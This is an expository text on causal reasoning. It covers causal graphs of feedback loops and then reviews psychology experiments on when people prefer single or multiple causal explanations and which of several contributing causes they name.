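An ordinary causal graph doesn't allow the obvious drawing of this example, with one arrow from temperature to heating and another back to temperature. To calculate probabilities from such a graph, we start with the variables that have no causes in it and work forwards to their effects, but a loop has no first variable. The drawing would also make temperature a cause of itself, when the temperature at one moment affects the temperature at a later one.

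The solution is to unroll the loop in time by giving each quantity a separate node at each step. The temperature at step 0 affects the heating at step 0, and both affect the temperature at step 1, along with the disturbance. The same arrows repeat for step 2. No path returns to its starting point, so the Markov condition applies again. Under simple feedback, someone who knows the disturbance and the temperature at step 1 learns nothing more about step 2 from the temperature at step 0. With integral control, the running total also needs a node, because earlier temperatures still affect the heating through it.

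Unrolling the loop turns two arrows into a long, repetitive graph that looks more like a chain with side branches than a circle. It also requires measurements at several times, but researchers often have only one set of readings from a system that has already settled. *Inferring causal pathways among three or more variables from steady-state correlations* notes that path analysis, a standard method for estimating the strength of causal routes, is difficult to apply to systems with loops.

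Weinberger uses dynamic causal models, which Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon developed in the 1990s. These models treat a quantity's rate of change as a separate variable. The current value and the rate of change together determine the next value, which again avoids the loop.

Their example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Suppose that 10 litres flow in every minute, and that the outflow in litres per minute is half the depth in centimetres. The water settles at a depth of 20 centimetres, where 10 litres also flow out every minute. If someone widens the drain so that the outflow doubles at any depth, 20 litres a minute will pour out at first. But the depth then falls to 10 centimetres, and the outflow returns to 10 litres a minute. A graph of the first minute therefore needs an arrow from the drain's size to the outflow. A graph of the settled bath doesn't, because the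 outflow then depends only on the inflow, and the drain's size affects only the pressure and the depth.

Weinberger points out that both graphs are correct, because the outflow after one minute and the outflow after ten minutes are different variables. Students learning about feedback have to distinguish these timescales, which may contribute to their errors.

The graph of the settled bath wrongly implies that the outflow would still match the flow from the tap if someone held the depth fixed by adding water from another source. Some researchers conclude that such graphs have no clear causal meaning. Weinberger replies that they are valid as long as nobody interferes with the loop that lets the system settle. This defence is reasonable for someone who already knows about the loop, but the graph doesn't show which interventions would disrupt that loop.

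### Causes that leave no correlation

The drain directly affects the outflow, but across baths that have settled, drain size and outflow are unrelated. The same can happen with temperature if many people are in surroundings that cool them by zero, one or two degrees per step, and their temperatures are recorded after they settle. Under simple feedback, people in colder surroundings have lower temperatures, so cooling and temperature are strongly correlated. Under integral control, everyone settles at 37, and any small differences caused by faulty thermometers are unrelated to the cooling.

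Cooling is still a cause of temperature. If the heating failed, the person who loses two degrees per step would be two degrees colder at the next step. But cooling also leads to more heating, and once the temperature has settled, cooling's direct effect on temperature and its effect through heating cancel out. This breaks the faithfulness condition, as Pearl's bell does. In these records, cooling and heating are perfectly correlated with each other, but neither is correlated with temperature, so a computer program that infers causes from the records might wrongly infer that neither affects temperature.

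A simple experiment could mislead an investigator in the same way. If they increase the cooling and wait for the temperature to settle, they will find it back at 37. To detect the effect, they have to hold the heating constant or take readings early. In the worked example, the temperature is nearly three degrees down after three steps. The cooling makes no difference to the final temperature as long as the controller keeps working.

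Early readings wouldn't help if the regulation were perfect at every moment. That would require feedforward control, which responds to a disturbance before the regulated quantity has changed. If the heating added two degrees in the same step that the cold removed two, the temperature would never move, and only interfering with the heating would show that the cold had any effect. Weinberger notes that the body's temperature regulation includes some feedforward control. This control is unlikely to cancel every disturbance exactly, so some correlation between the cold and the temperature will usually remain, but it may be far weaker than the cold's direct effect.

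## Experiments on choosing between one cause and several

A doctor who attributes three symptoms to an underactive thyroid cites one cause where another doctor might cite three. Psychologists have often tested such choices, usually with invented diseases. In the best-known version, nearly everyone picks the single cause, but with other causal patterns the preference weakens or reverses.

### One disease or two

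In 1993 the psychologists Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall asked people to rate two explanations for why a woman called Cheryl felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. One was that she was pregnant, and the other was that she had mononucleosis (glandular fever), had stopped exercising and had a virus. Participants rated pregnancy higher both for how good an explanation it was and for how probable it was.

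Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that these participants may have been judging probability alone. If the four conditions are about equally common, a woman is much less likely to have three of them than to have one. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also asked how probable each condition was on its own. For every set of materials, the product of the separate causes' probabilities was lower than the probability of the single cause.

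Lombrozo designed a task that other researchers have often reused. Participants imagine they are doctors on the planet Zorg, where an alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels, and nothing else causes either symptom. Participants then choose the most satisfying of six explanations, which are each disease alone and each pair of diseases.

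In the first experiment, 96% of participants chose Tritchet's syndrome alone. When they gave their reasons, 39% of them said that one disease was more likely than two, and another 39% said that it was enough to explain both symptoms. Only 17% mentioned simplicity.

As with the thyroid diagnosis, this choice could reflect a preference for common causes or just for fewer causes. Participants also knew nothing about how common the diseases were. If they assumed all three were equally common and each affected fewer than half of the aliens, one disease was more probable than two.

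### When two diseases are more probable

In her second experiment, Lombrozo gave 144 students the base rate of each disease, the proportion of the population that has it. The disease that caused both symptoms affected 50 of the planet's 750 aliens in every condition. In one condition, the other two diseases affected 268 and 280. If the diseases are independent, about 100 aliens will have both (268 × 280 / 750), so the two-disease explanation is twice as probable as the one-disease explanation. In the most extreme condition, the other diseases affected 610 and 620 aliens, which made two diseases ten times as probable as one.

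A third experiment, with 108 students, replaced the numbers with pictures. Participants saw 75 aliens for each disease, and a sign such as a red dot on the forehead showed which aliens had it. The table shows how many people chose the single disease in each experiment.

| Relative probability | After reading numbers | After seeing aliens |
|---|---|---|
| One disease 15 times as probable | 94% | 96% |
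| Two diseases slightly more probable (10 to 9) | 89% | 59% |
| Two diseases twice as probable | 67% | 56% |
| Two diseases ten times as probable | 39% | 41% |

Participants clearly took account of the base rates, but most needed a lot of evidence before accepting two diseases. Lombrozo describes this as a head start for the simpler explanation. In the second experiment, the group chose as if one disease were four times as probable as two before the base rates were considered. When the base rates made two diseases twice as probable, this head start would still make one disease the more probable explanation by two to one, which matches the 67% of participants who chose it. The calculation assumes that people choose explanations in proportion to their probability. Someone who always picked the explanation favored by the base rates would never have chosen one disease in that condition.

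In the second experiment, 69% of participants solved a separate problem that required multiplying two probabilities, but they were not significantly more likely than the rest to choose two diseases. When Lombrozo told participants in a fourth experiment that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who saw the same base rates without that figure. Asking for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one had less effect, with 46% still choosing one disease. People seem to fall back on simplicity when they would otherwise have to work out how often two causes occur together.

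Other studies had similar results. Lombrozo reports that in 1994 David Lagnado told 20 computer science students how probable the pair of diseases was, and that most of them followed the probabilities. Each student saw every version of the problem, though, which probably made its purpose obvious. In *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation*, Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020) had 221 Japanese students judge one explanation at a time rather than compare them directly, and supplied the probability of the pair whenever an explanation cited two diseases. The students' estimates depended heavily on how many symptoms the explanation covered, but not on how many causes it cited. The number of causes affected estimates only in a second experiment, after the researchers had taught participants about the structure of explanations.

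Lombrozo also found that people's choices were linked to their memory of how common a disease was. In the experiment with pictures, the disease that caused both symptoms affected about 7% of the aliens. When two diseases were twice as probable as one, participants who still chose the single disease estimated that it affected 19%, while those who chose two estimated 8%. Both groups were about equally accurate on the other diseases. Lombrozo suspected that choosing an explanation had distorted people's memory of how common its cause was, but a faulty memory could also have led them to the choice.

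### Preschoolers and a toy with a fan

Bonawitz and Lombrozo, in *Occam's Rattle*, adapted the task for children aged about four and five, using a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip placed in the toy turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter put a mixture of chips into a bag and pretended to knock it over, so that one or two chips seemed to fall into the toy. The light and the fan both came on, and the experimenter asked the children what had fallen in, without giving them a list of options.

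When the bag held one blue chip, three red and three green, 8 of 16 children said that a blue chip had fallen in, and only one said that a red and a green chip had. When it held one blue chip, 18 red and 18 green, 5 children said blue and 10 said red and green. Bonawitz and Lombrozo conclude that young children start with a preference for one cause, but that probability can outweigh this preference.

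The evidence for that starting preference is weaker than the eight-to-one split suggests. Only half of the children in the first group named a single cause, and seven gave answers that cite more causes than necessary, such as a blue chip and a red one. In a second experiment, the children first saw that a mechanical claw could pick up one or two chips. When the two explanations were equally probable, 10 of 20 children named one chip, 5 named the pair that would work and 5 gave another answer.

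Adults who did the first version showed no preference for one cause. Even with the smallest number of red and green chips, 10 of 16 named the pair, and with the largest number 15 of 16 did. Bonawitz and Lombrozo think adults could work out the probabilities in this task. Their calculation that the two explanations were equally probable counts every outcome that includes a blue chip, such as a blue and a red, in favour of the simple explanation. A blue chip falling in alone was only a third as probable as a red and a green, so an adult who took "a blue chip" to mean only a blue chip had good reason to name the pair.

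### Counting unexplained causes

An explanation has greater node simplicity when it cites fewer causes, and greater root simplicity when it leaves fewer of those causes unexplained. The standard task doesn't separate the two, because the single-disease explanation is simpler by both measures. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (Pacer and Lombrozo) separated them by letting one disease cause another. The title refers to Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more than we need.

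They used two patterns, with new roles for the diseases. In the chain, Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which always causes both of Treda's symptoms. In the diamond, Hummel's disease can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's diseases, which produce the symptoms only when a patient has both diseases. The top half of the diamond has a common-cause structure, and the bottom half has a conjunctive common-effect structure. In both patterns, the diseases that directly cause the symptoms can also develop without Hummel's disease.

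Participants chose between a fuller explanation, in which Hummel's disease caused the other disease or diseases, and a shorter one, in which Treda did not have Hummel's and developed the other disease or diseases independently. In the diamond, the fuller explanation has three causes, of which only Hummel's is unexplained, while the shorter one has two, both unexplained.

| Pattern | Explanation | Causes cited | Unexplained causes | Chose it |
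|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | With Hummel's | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Chain | Without Hummel's | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| Diamond | With Hummel's | 3 | 1 | 83% |
| Diamond | Without Hummel's | 2 | 2 | 17% |

People showed no clear preference in the chain and strongly preferred the fuller explanation in the diamond, as root simplicity predicts. If they had wanted to cite as few causes as possible, they would have preferred the shorter explanation in both patterns. The diamond result is better evidence that people like common causes than the standard task provides, because here the common cause made the explanation longer.

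The experiment had only 36 participants after Pacer and Lombrozo excluded those who failed reading checks. Participants may also have assumed that two diseases would rarely occur together without a shared cause. A second experiment, with 291 people, tested this by showing them 120 aliens and marking which diseases each one had. In one version of the diamond, 36 aliens had Tritchet's and Morad's without Hummel's, and 18 had all three. If people had chosen in proportion to these frequencies, a third would have picked the fuller explanation, with all three diseases, but 69% did. In the chain, choices followed the frequencies closely. The preference in the diamond disappeared only when the fuller explanation was also the more probable. People then chose it about as often as the frequencies warranted.

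The third experiment returned to the question about memory. All 168 participants saw the diamond. Half estimated how many aliens had each combination of diseases before explaining Treda's symptoms, and the other half afterwards. When the frequencies didn't favour the fuller explanation, people who had already chosen it exaggerated the evidence for it more than those who chose it after estimating. Making the choice therefore seems to distort memory.

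But it isn't the only source of error. In one condition, three times as many aliens had the two diseases without Hummel's as had all three diseases. Even people who estimated first remembered the two combinations as about equally common, according to Pacer and Lombrozo's regression.

In the fourth experiment, with 117 people, the shorter explanation was always twice as probable as the fuller one, but the strength of the link between Hummel's disease and the other two diseases varied. With the strongest link, 18 of the 19 aliens with Hummel's had both of the other diseases. With the weakest, 18 of 39 did, hardly more than the proportion among aliens without Hummel's. People chose the fuller explanation more often when the link was strong. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that knowing about a strong root cause is useful because it helps us predict and control several effects at once. Another, simpler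 interpretation is that people are reluctant to blame a disease that makes almost no difference. Even with the weakest link, though, about half of the participants chose the fuller explanation, more than the third that would match the frequencies.

Pacer and Lombrozo excluded between 43% and 57% of participants in each of their four experiments for failing reading checks. They got very similar results when they repeated their analyses with looser criteria, but those criteria still excluded many of the people who had failed the stricter checks. The findings therefore apply most securely to people who read the instructions carefully.

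### A preference that depends on the pattern

In most of these tasks, people had two or more effects to explain. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo asked whether people still prefer one cause when there is only one effect. Each of their 544 adult participants read a simple and a complex explanation for one of three causal patterns.

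People's preference for one cause was strongest when the alternative was two causes with one effect each. It was modest when the alternative was two causes that jointly produced a single effect. When either of two causes was enough to produce a single effect, the preference reversed and people preferred to cite both, as a doctor might blame a patient's tiredness on both night shifts and a lack of iron when either would explain it.

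This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for fewer causes, or for fewer unexplained causes. People most wanted a second cause when each cause was enough alone, even though any version of Ockham's principle would make the second unnecessary. People seem to prefer a single cause mainly when it explains several effects that would otherwise need separate explanations.

Assumptions about probability partly explain these preferences. When Liquin and Lombrozo specified and matched the base rates of the causes and how likely they were to produce the effect, the preference for one cause weakened and the preference for two sometimes reversed. So when people don't know the probabilities, they may assume different ones for different patterns.

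### When people want more causes

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, describe a trade-off that could lead people to prefer either simple or complex explanations. Simple explanations generally have a higher prior probability, but complex ones often account for the data better. They propose an "opponent heuristic" account, in which people treat simplicity as a sign of higher prior probability and complexity as a sign of better fit to the data.

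The earlier tiredness example shows this trade-off. Of the people who both worked nights and lacked iron, 96% were tired, compared with 80% of those who only worked nights, so citing both causes makes the tiredness less surprising. But 1,280 of the tired people only worked nights, while 384 had both causes. Having both causes would be more probable than night work alone only if more than about 45% of people lacked iron. Someone who considers only how well the causes account for the tiredness will cite both, and will usually be wrong if the causes are rare.

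Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*, found that preferences varied, and that people favoured complex explanations more when they learned how the causes worked. A 2017 study by the same group used real explanations, most of them from an internet forum where people ask for simple answers to difficult questions. Readers tended to give higher ratings to explanations with more root causes, the opposite of what root simplicity predicts.

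The group then ran an experiment with 90 people and six questions. One question was why China's population kept rising under the one-child policy. Some participants read that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural families. Others read that people were living longer and that wealthy couples could afford the fines, and the rest read both explanations together. For all six questions, the combined explanation scored higher than the average of its two parts. But it was also longer and more detailed, and it scored clearly higher than the better part for only three of the questions.

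Unlike the doctors on Zorg, these readers didn't have to work out which causes were present, and they could trust that the stated causes were real. Adding a cause can only lower the probability that the whole explanation is true, but a reader who doesn't doubt any of the causes has no reason to care about that. For such a reader, each extra cause just makes the outcome easier to understand.

In the dissertation *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations*, Lim (2018) argues that people want an explanation to be as complex as the thing it explains. Lim first re-examined data from earlier research, then ran studies in which participants predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, wrote their own explanations and evaluated ones that Lim supplied. A final study looked for the same pattern in data from Amazon.com. Lim reports that the re-examined data and all the new studies supported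 the idea.

Complexity matching would explain why people tend to attribute two symptoms on an imaginary planet to one disease but the growth of a country's population to several causes. But researchers don't all use "complex" in the same sense. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, exclude Lim and Oppenheimer's later paper from their comparison of studies because it relied on people's own ratings of complexity. An explanation can seem complex because it is long, technical or detailed, even if it cites only one cause. Matching may therefore be better evidence of how elaborate an explanation people want than of which causal pattern they prefer.

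### The diseases an explanation leaves out

Even in the standard task, it isn't always obvious which explanation is more probable. Suppose one disease causes both of a patient's symptoms and affects 5% of people. A second disease causes only the first symptom and affects 20%, and a third causes only the other and affects 30%. The three diseases occur independently, always produce their symptoms, and are the only causes of them. Of 10,000 people, 1,070 will have both symptoms, for the following reasons.

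| Diseases present | People with both symptoms |
|---|---|
| The first only | 280 |
| The second and third only | 570 |
| The first and one of the others | 190 |
| All three | 30 |

If "the patient has the first disease" leaves open whether she has the others too, it is true of 500 people (280 + 190 + 30). On the same reading, "the patient has the second and third diseases" is true of 600 people, including the 30 with all three. The odds in favour of the two-disease explanation are 0.06 to 0.05, or 6 to 5. But if each explanation rules out the diseases it doesn't mention, only the first two rows count, and the odds are about 0.057 to 0.028, or roughly 2 to 1.

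The gap arises because the single-disease explanation requires the absence of two fairly common diseases, while the two-disease explanation requires the absence of only one rare disease. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo use Elliott Sober's names for the two readings. An "agnostic" explanation leaves open whether unmentioned causes are present, and an "atheist" one includes the claim that they are absent.

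Lombrozo's 2007 calculations did not assume that the patient lacked the diseases an option left unmentioned. In one condition, two diseases were more probable than one by 10 to 9. Ruling out the unmentioned diseases raises those odds to about 2 to 1, yet 89% of the participants who read the numbers chose one disease. If participants took each option to mean those diseases and no others, they favored a single cause more strongly than the original calculations indicate.

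Vrantsidis and Lombrozo tested whether people neglect absent causes by telling participants explicitly which causes were absent. In their first study, they asked 291 people about antique clocks that ran slow and skipped hours. Misplaced spring-plugs always caused both problems, while worn gears caused one and a winding malfunction caused the other. Participants compared an explanation in which only the spring-plugs were at fault with one in which the gears were worn and the winding malfunctioned, but the spring-plugs were not misplaced.

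The single fault was four times as probable as the pair when each fault affected 20% of clocks, but the pair was four times as probable when each affected 80%, because few clocks would have neither of two such common faults. People who took the absence of faults into account should therefore have switched from favouring one fault to favouring two, with equal confidence. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour one fault, the average rating dropped only from 1.84 to 1.13. Among participants whose answers covered both situations, 43% always favoured the single fault and 14% switched as they should have.

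The second study made the absences harder to ignore. In one scenario, machine A takes 4 ounces of oil, machines B and C take 2 ounces each, and exactly 4 ounces are missing from the store. Someone who thinks machine A was refilled has to assume the others were not, or more oil would be missing. In a comparison scenario, refilling the extra machines would not have changed what needed explaining. When the absences mattered, 34% of people correctly switched, compared with 16% when they didn't. When people wrote their own explanations, 23% mentioned an absent cause in the first scenario and 4% in the second.

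A third study replaced the absence of a cause with something that had its own effects. For example, a machine that wasn't in high-power mode was in low-power mode and used a little electricity, whereas in the comparison scenario it was off. This also reduced the unwarranted preference for one cause.

These studies make a good case that people often overlook what an explanation rules out. But this neglect can't account for every result, because in Pacer and Lombrozo's diamond it would have pushed people toward the shorter explanation, and most chose the fuller one. In the shorter explanation, Treda had Tritchet's and Morad's diseases but not Hummel's. Anyone who ignored the absence of Hummel's would have considered only whether Treda had the other two diseases, which includes every case in which Hummel's caused them both. The shorter explanation would then have to be at least as probable as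 the fuller one.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo also found that people preferred the single fault more strongly when they knew a clock had both problems than when they were guessing about a clock picked at random. The ratio of the two explanations' probabilities was the same in both cases, because either explanation guaranteed the problems. Having something to explain apparently makes people favor a single cause more.

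### Explaining an outcome and producing it

The psychologists Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman offer a reason for that appeal in *Doing things efficiently*, which reports seven experiments with 2,820 participants. They compared people's judgements of which cause or causes best explain an outcome with their judgements of the best way to bring it about, and found similar preferences in both. In Bonawitz and Lombrozo's toy, for instance, a blue chip would be both a neat explanation of why the light and fan are on and an easy way to turn them on. If people preferred one cause only because they thought it more likely to have occurred, they would have no obvious reason to prefer it as a method.

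Sehl and colleagues conclude that people like to achieve goals efficiently, including the goal of explaining something. According to the University of Waterloo's *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, Sehl said that causes became more appealing for both explaining things and achieving goals when they were more common and more reliable. Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* reports that people given some kinds of probability information were willing to accept more causes than they needed.

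People who answer two questions similarly may have used a different mental process for each. For example, a reliable cause is a good method because it is likely to work. It is also a good explanation because it makes the outcome unsurprising. People might appreciate these advantages separately.

The account fits the diamond if efficiency means having fewer causes to start, rather than fewer to mention. Someone who wanted to give Treda both symptoms would need to start only one disease, Hummel's, and the rest would follow. The account fits less well with Liquin and Lombrozo's case of a single effect with two sufficient causes. People preferred to cite both causes, although someone who wanted to produce the effect would need only one.

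## Experiments on which cause people name when several contributed

In the task set on the planet Zorg, participants had to work out which diseases an alien had. Often, though, people already know what happened and only have to choose which of several causes to mention. After a forest fire, for example, they name the lit match and not the oxygen, although the fire needed both.

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that people using common sense pick out two kinds of cause, abnormal events and voluntary human choices. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, concludes that psychological experiments support both principles and can make them more precise. The experiments on common effects show that the principle about abnormal events needs a large exception, and the experiments on chains mostly concern the principle about voluntary choices.

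### Broken rules and rare events

An event can be abnormal because it rarely happens or because it breaks a rule. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes a well-known test of the second kind. A professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her without one when she needs to take a message. If only assistants may take pens, people tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They say so less often if both are allowed to. In another version, professors always took pens and assistants never did, and people still tended to pick the professor, who broke the rule, over the assistant, who did something unusual.

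One person's misconduct can also make someone else seem less of a cause. In the American case of Carter v. Towne (1870), a man sold gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt then hid it where they knew the child could reach it. The child found it and got hurt. The court held that the seller had not caused the injury because the guardians had been negligent.

Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Causal superseding*, looked for the same effect in ordinary people. In one experiment, 234 participants read that Suzy and Billy walked into a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector. Suzy was supposed to be there. In one version Billy was too, but in the other he had been told to stay away. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Suzy had caused the detector to go off. When the detector reacted only to two or more people, the average rating was 4.11 if Billy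 had permission and 2.46 if he didn't. When one person was enough to set it off, Billy's disobedience made no difference (4.62 and 4.53).

The same thing happened with chance events in a board game, which Alex won after tossing heads and rolling a 12. When he needed both heads and a good roll, people rated the coin 5.19 on average if almost any roll would have been good enough, and 2.88 if only a 12 would. When either heads or a good roll was enough, the ratings were 4.27 and 4.46, which were not reliably different.

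In another experiment, Billy and Suzy unintentionally deleted emails that contained dangerous viruses, and participants thought this outcome was very good. Suzy's rating still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 when Billy had broken a rule, which suggests that people don't lower her rating just to excuse her from blame.

### The reversal

Icard and colleagues used the same kind of story but asked about Billy, the person whose behaviour varied. They analysed answers from 426 people in their first experiment, in which Billy broke a rule. The second experiment, with 370 people, used causes that were likely or unlikely. The table shows how strongly people agreed, on average, that the cause in question brought about the outcome.

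| What made the cause abnormal | Structure | Normal cause | Abnormal cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke a rule | Both causes needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| It broke a rule | Either cause enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| It was improbable | Both causes needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| It was improbable | Either cause enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

People rated an abnormal cause as more of a cause when the outcome needed both causes, but as less of one when either was enough. The second result is hard to reconcile with the theory that people call someone a cause because they blame them, since Billy's disobedience made him seem less of a cause of the alarm. Blame may still play some part. Breaking a rule raised the rule-breaker's rating less in the story with a good outcome than in the others, perhaps because people don't like to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

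These ratings compare the same cause in two versions of a story, so they don't directly show which of two causes someone would name. *Inference From Explanation*, by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, describes a 2020 experiment by Gerstenberg and Icard in which people had to choose. Participants watched clips of two balls rolling towards a third. Each of the first two had to get past a barrier, and one barrier let balls through 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the final clip, both balls got through and the third ball went through a gate. If the third ball needed a push from both, participants explained its movement by the ball that was unlikely to get through. If one push was enough, they chose the ball that was likely to get through. They made these choices even though nobody in the clips broke a rule or deserved blame.

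Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, repeated the test with a toy music box powered by spinning stars, some more reliable than others. A big box needed two stars to play and a small box needed one. One box could test both structures, because the big box plays only if both stars spin and stays silent if either fails. Among 51 adults, 78% chose the abnormal event when the outcome needed both causes, and 79% chose the normal one when either was enough. In a second experiment with 55 adults, the figures were 67% and 86%, though the 67% was not reliably different from chance.

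Unlike the adults, 61 of the 64 children, aged five to seven, chose the normal event in the two experiments, whatever the structure. In a third experiment, with billiard balls, they could see how the outcome was produced, and they chose the abnormal cause more often when the outcome needed both causes. An earlier study found that five-year-olds, like adults, blame a hedgehog who takes pens against the rules, but those children may just have matched a bad outcome with a naughty animal. The adult pattern therefore seems to depend on abilities that children of this age don't reliably apply to an unfamiliar machine.

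Many of the children first answered "both", and the experimenter had to press them to pick one. Liquin and Lombrozo found that adults also tend to prefer an explanation that cites both causes when either would have been enough. The reversal shows which cause people put first when they may name only one, but not that they think that cause is the whole explanation.

### Imagining how things might have gone

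Icard and colleagues suggest that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives to what happened, and that normal events come to mind more easily than abnormal ones. Sometimes people imagine the cause absent and check whether it was necessary, meaning that the outcome would have failed without it. Sometimes they imagine it present and check whether it was sufficient, meaning that the outcome would still have followed if other things had been a little different. Their measure of the strength of a cause C is

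P(not C) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

Here P(C) stands for how normal C is, which covers rules as well as frequencies. If the outcome needs both C and another cause A, the necessity of C is 1 and its sufficiency is P(A). If either cause is enough and both occurred, the necessity of C is 0 and its sufficiency is 1. People think more about the absence of a cause when it is abnormal, which raises its score if the outcome would not have happened without it and lowers its score if the outcome would have happened anyway.

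The psychologist Tadeg Quillien proposed a different measure, which Tasoff (2020) describes in *The Psychology of Causality*. Quillien suggests that people imagine other ways events could have gone and, like a scientist analysing data, judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the outcome across those alternatives. In Tasoff's example, a professor called Carl asks Alice, who approves nearly everything, and Bill, who rejects most requests, to approve funding for a project. Both approve, and Carl gets his money. Most people would credit Bill if Carl needed both approvals, and Alice if he needed only one.

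To see why, suppose that Alice approves 90% of requests and Bill 20%, independently of each other. In 100 imagined cases, both approve 18 times, only Alice approves 72 times, only Bill approves twice and neither approves 8 times. If Carl needs both approvals, he gets funding in 18 cases. Bill approves in all of those and only two others, so his approval is an excellent guide to whether Carl gets funding. Alice also approves in all 18, but she approves in 72 others where Carl gets nothing. If one approval is enough, Carl gets funding in 92 cases. Alice approves in 90 of them and Bill in only 20.

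| Approvals needed | Approver | Funded if they approve | Funded if they don't | Correlation with funding | Icard and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Alice | 20% | 0% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Both | Bill | 90% | 0% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Either | Alice | 100% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Either | Bill | 100% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Quillien's measure is the correlation between cause and effect, which also depends on how often the cause occurs. If Alice approved only half of all requests, and Carl needed both approvals, her approval would still raise his chances of funding from 0% to 20%. But the correlation between her approval and funding would rise from 0.16 to 0.33, so the model correctly treats a cause as stronger when it is rarer.

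Both measures produce the reversal, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Quillien tested his measure on data from a lottery experiment by Adam Morris and colleagues, which varied the chances of two draws. Tasoff reports that Quillien's measure matched the data better than any earlier model. Its advantage came from the game in which players needed both draws to win. When either draw was enough, the measure of Icard and colleagues did about as well.

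Quillien's model has more trouble explaining judgments about Alex's board game. When either the coin or the dice could win the game, the coin's correlation with winning is 0.97 if only a 12 would do and 0.12 if almost any roll would, because Alex would then usually win whatever the coin did. But people rated the coin almost the same in both versions, as Icard and colleagues' measure predicts. Morris's larger study found a difference in the direction Quillien's model predicts, but it was weak and came mostly from games in which the other draw was certain to succeed.

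The older measure also predicts that when an outcome needs two causes, making one of them less normal adds more to its strength if the other is abnormal too. Under the formula, lowering P(C) from 0.9 to 0.2 adds 0.07 to C's strength if the other cause has a value of 0.9, but 0.56 if it has a value of 0.2. Knobe and Icard found support for this prediction in a study of 1,008 people.

### Choosing a link in a chain

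In a common-effect structure, neither cause explains the other. In a chain, people can choose how far back to go, since naming the first link in a sense accounts for the rest, while naming only the last leaves open what caused it.

Spellman (1997), in *Crediting Causality*, proposed that people credit each event in a sequence according to how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. Suppose a player wins if two coins both land heads. The first head raises the chance of winning from 25% to 50% and the second from 50% to 100%, so the second toss should get more credit. Spellman's four experiments with college students supported this account.

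The same rule can favour the first link of a causal chain. Suppose that one patient in ten has the knee injury from the earlier example, where the injury leads to weight gain and then to broken sleep. The probability of broken sleep is about 0.22 before we know about the knee. The injury raises it to 0.66, and the weight gain then raises it only a little further, to 0.8, so the injury should get most of the credit. If only 20% of injured patients gained weight, the injury would make little difference and the weight gain would get most of the credit.

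People seem to consider more than probability. Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, found that people tend to prefer the more recent cause when a chain consists of physical events. But if the earlier cause is a human action, they trace the outcome back to it. For example, if lightning fells a tree that brings down a power line, and the line starts a fire, they might blame the power line, but if someone cut the tree down, they would probably blame that person.

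A voluntary act can also stop people from looking further back for a cause. Kominsky and colleagues review studies of chains in which two people contribute to some harm. People judge the first person to be less of a cause when the second acted voluntarily than when the second had no choice.

It is less clear why people have this preference for human choices. *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four experiments on chains that ended badly, for instance in a forest fire. People judged voluntary actions to be better explanations than physical causes, and measures of how much each cause changed the probability of the outcome generally did not predict this. Judgements of how far society could control the cause did account for it. Society can forbid people to light fires, for example, but can't prevent lightning. In their 2010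 study, the same researchers found that judgements of sufficiency explained part of the preference, so people may also think that a determined person is more likely than a natural event to bring the outcome about.

Quillien's measure does not easily explain these results. In a chain without side branches, an early link never predicts the outcome better than the last link, so people who went by correlation alone would never prefer the early one. People may give early causes extra credit even when no human action is involved. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues taught 47 students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A usually caused B, and either B or C could cause D. The researchers tested newer versions of Quillien's model, in which people imagine alternatives close to what happened. The best versions matched the students' average ratings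 closely (a correlation of about 0.95). But for a mouse with all four hormones, the students rated A as more responsible for D than the models predicted. The models also fitted individual students' ratings much less well than the averages.

### What a listener learns from one cause

If speakers choose which cause to name in a regular way, listeners can use the choice to infer facts the speaker hasn't stated. Kirfel and colleagues give the example of Suzy, who has to pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school. Her flatmate knows that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but has forgotten which. When Suzy says that she got in because she passed anatomy, the flatmate can guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

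In their first experiment, Kirfel and colleagues told participants whether an outcome needed both causes or only one, and which cause a speaker had named. Participants then inferred whether that cause was normal. In the second experiment, participants knew whether the named cause was normal and inferred whether the outcome had needed both causes or only one. In both experiments, participants linked naming an abnormal cause to outcomes that needed both causes, and naming a normal cause to outcomes that needed only one. This held whether the abnormal cause broke a rule or was improbable.

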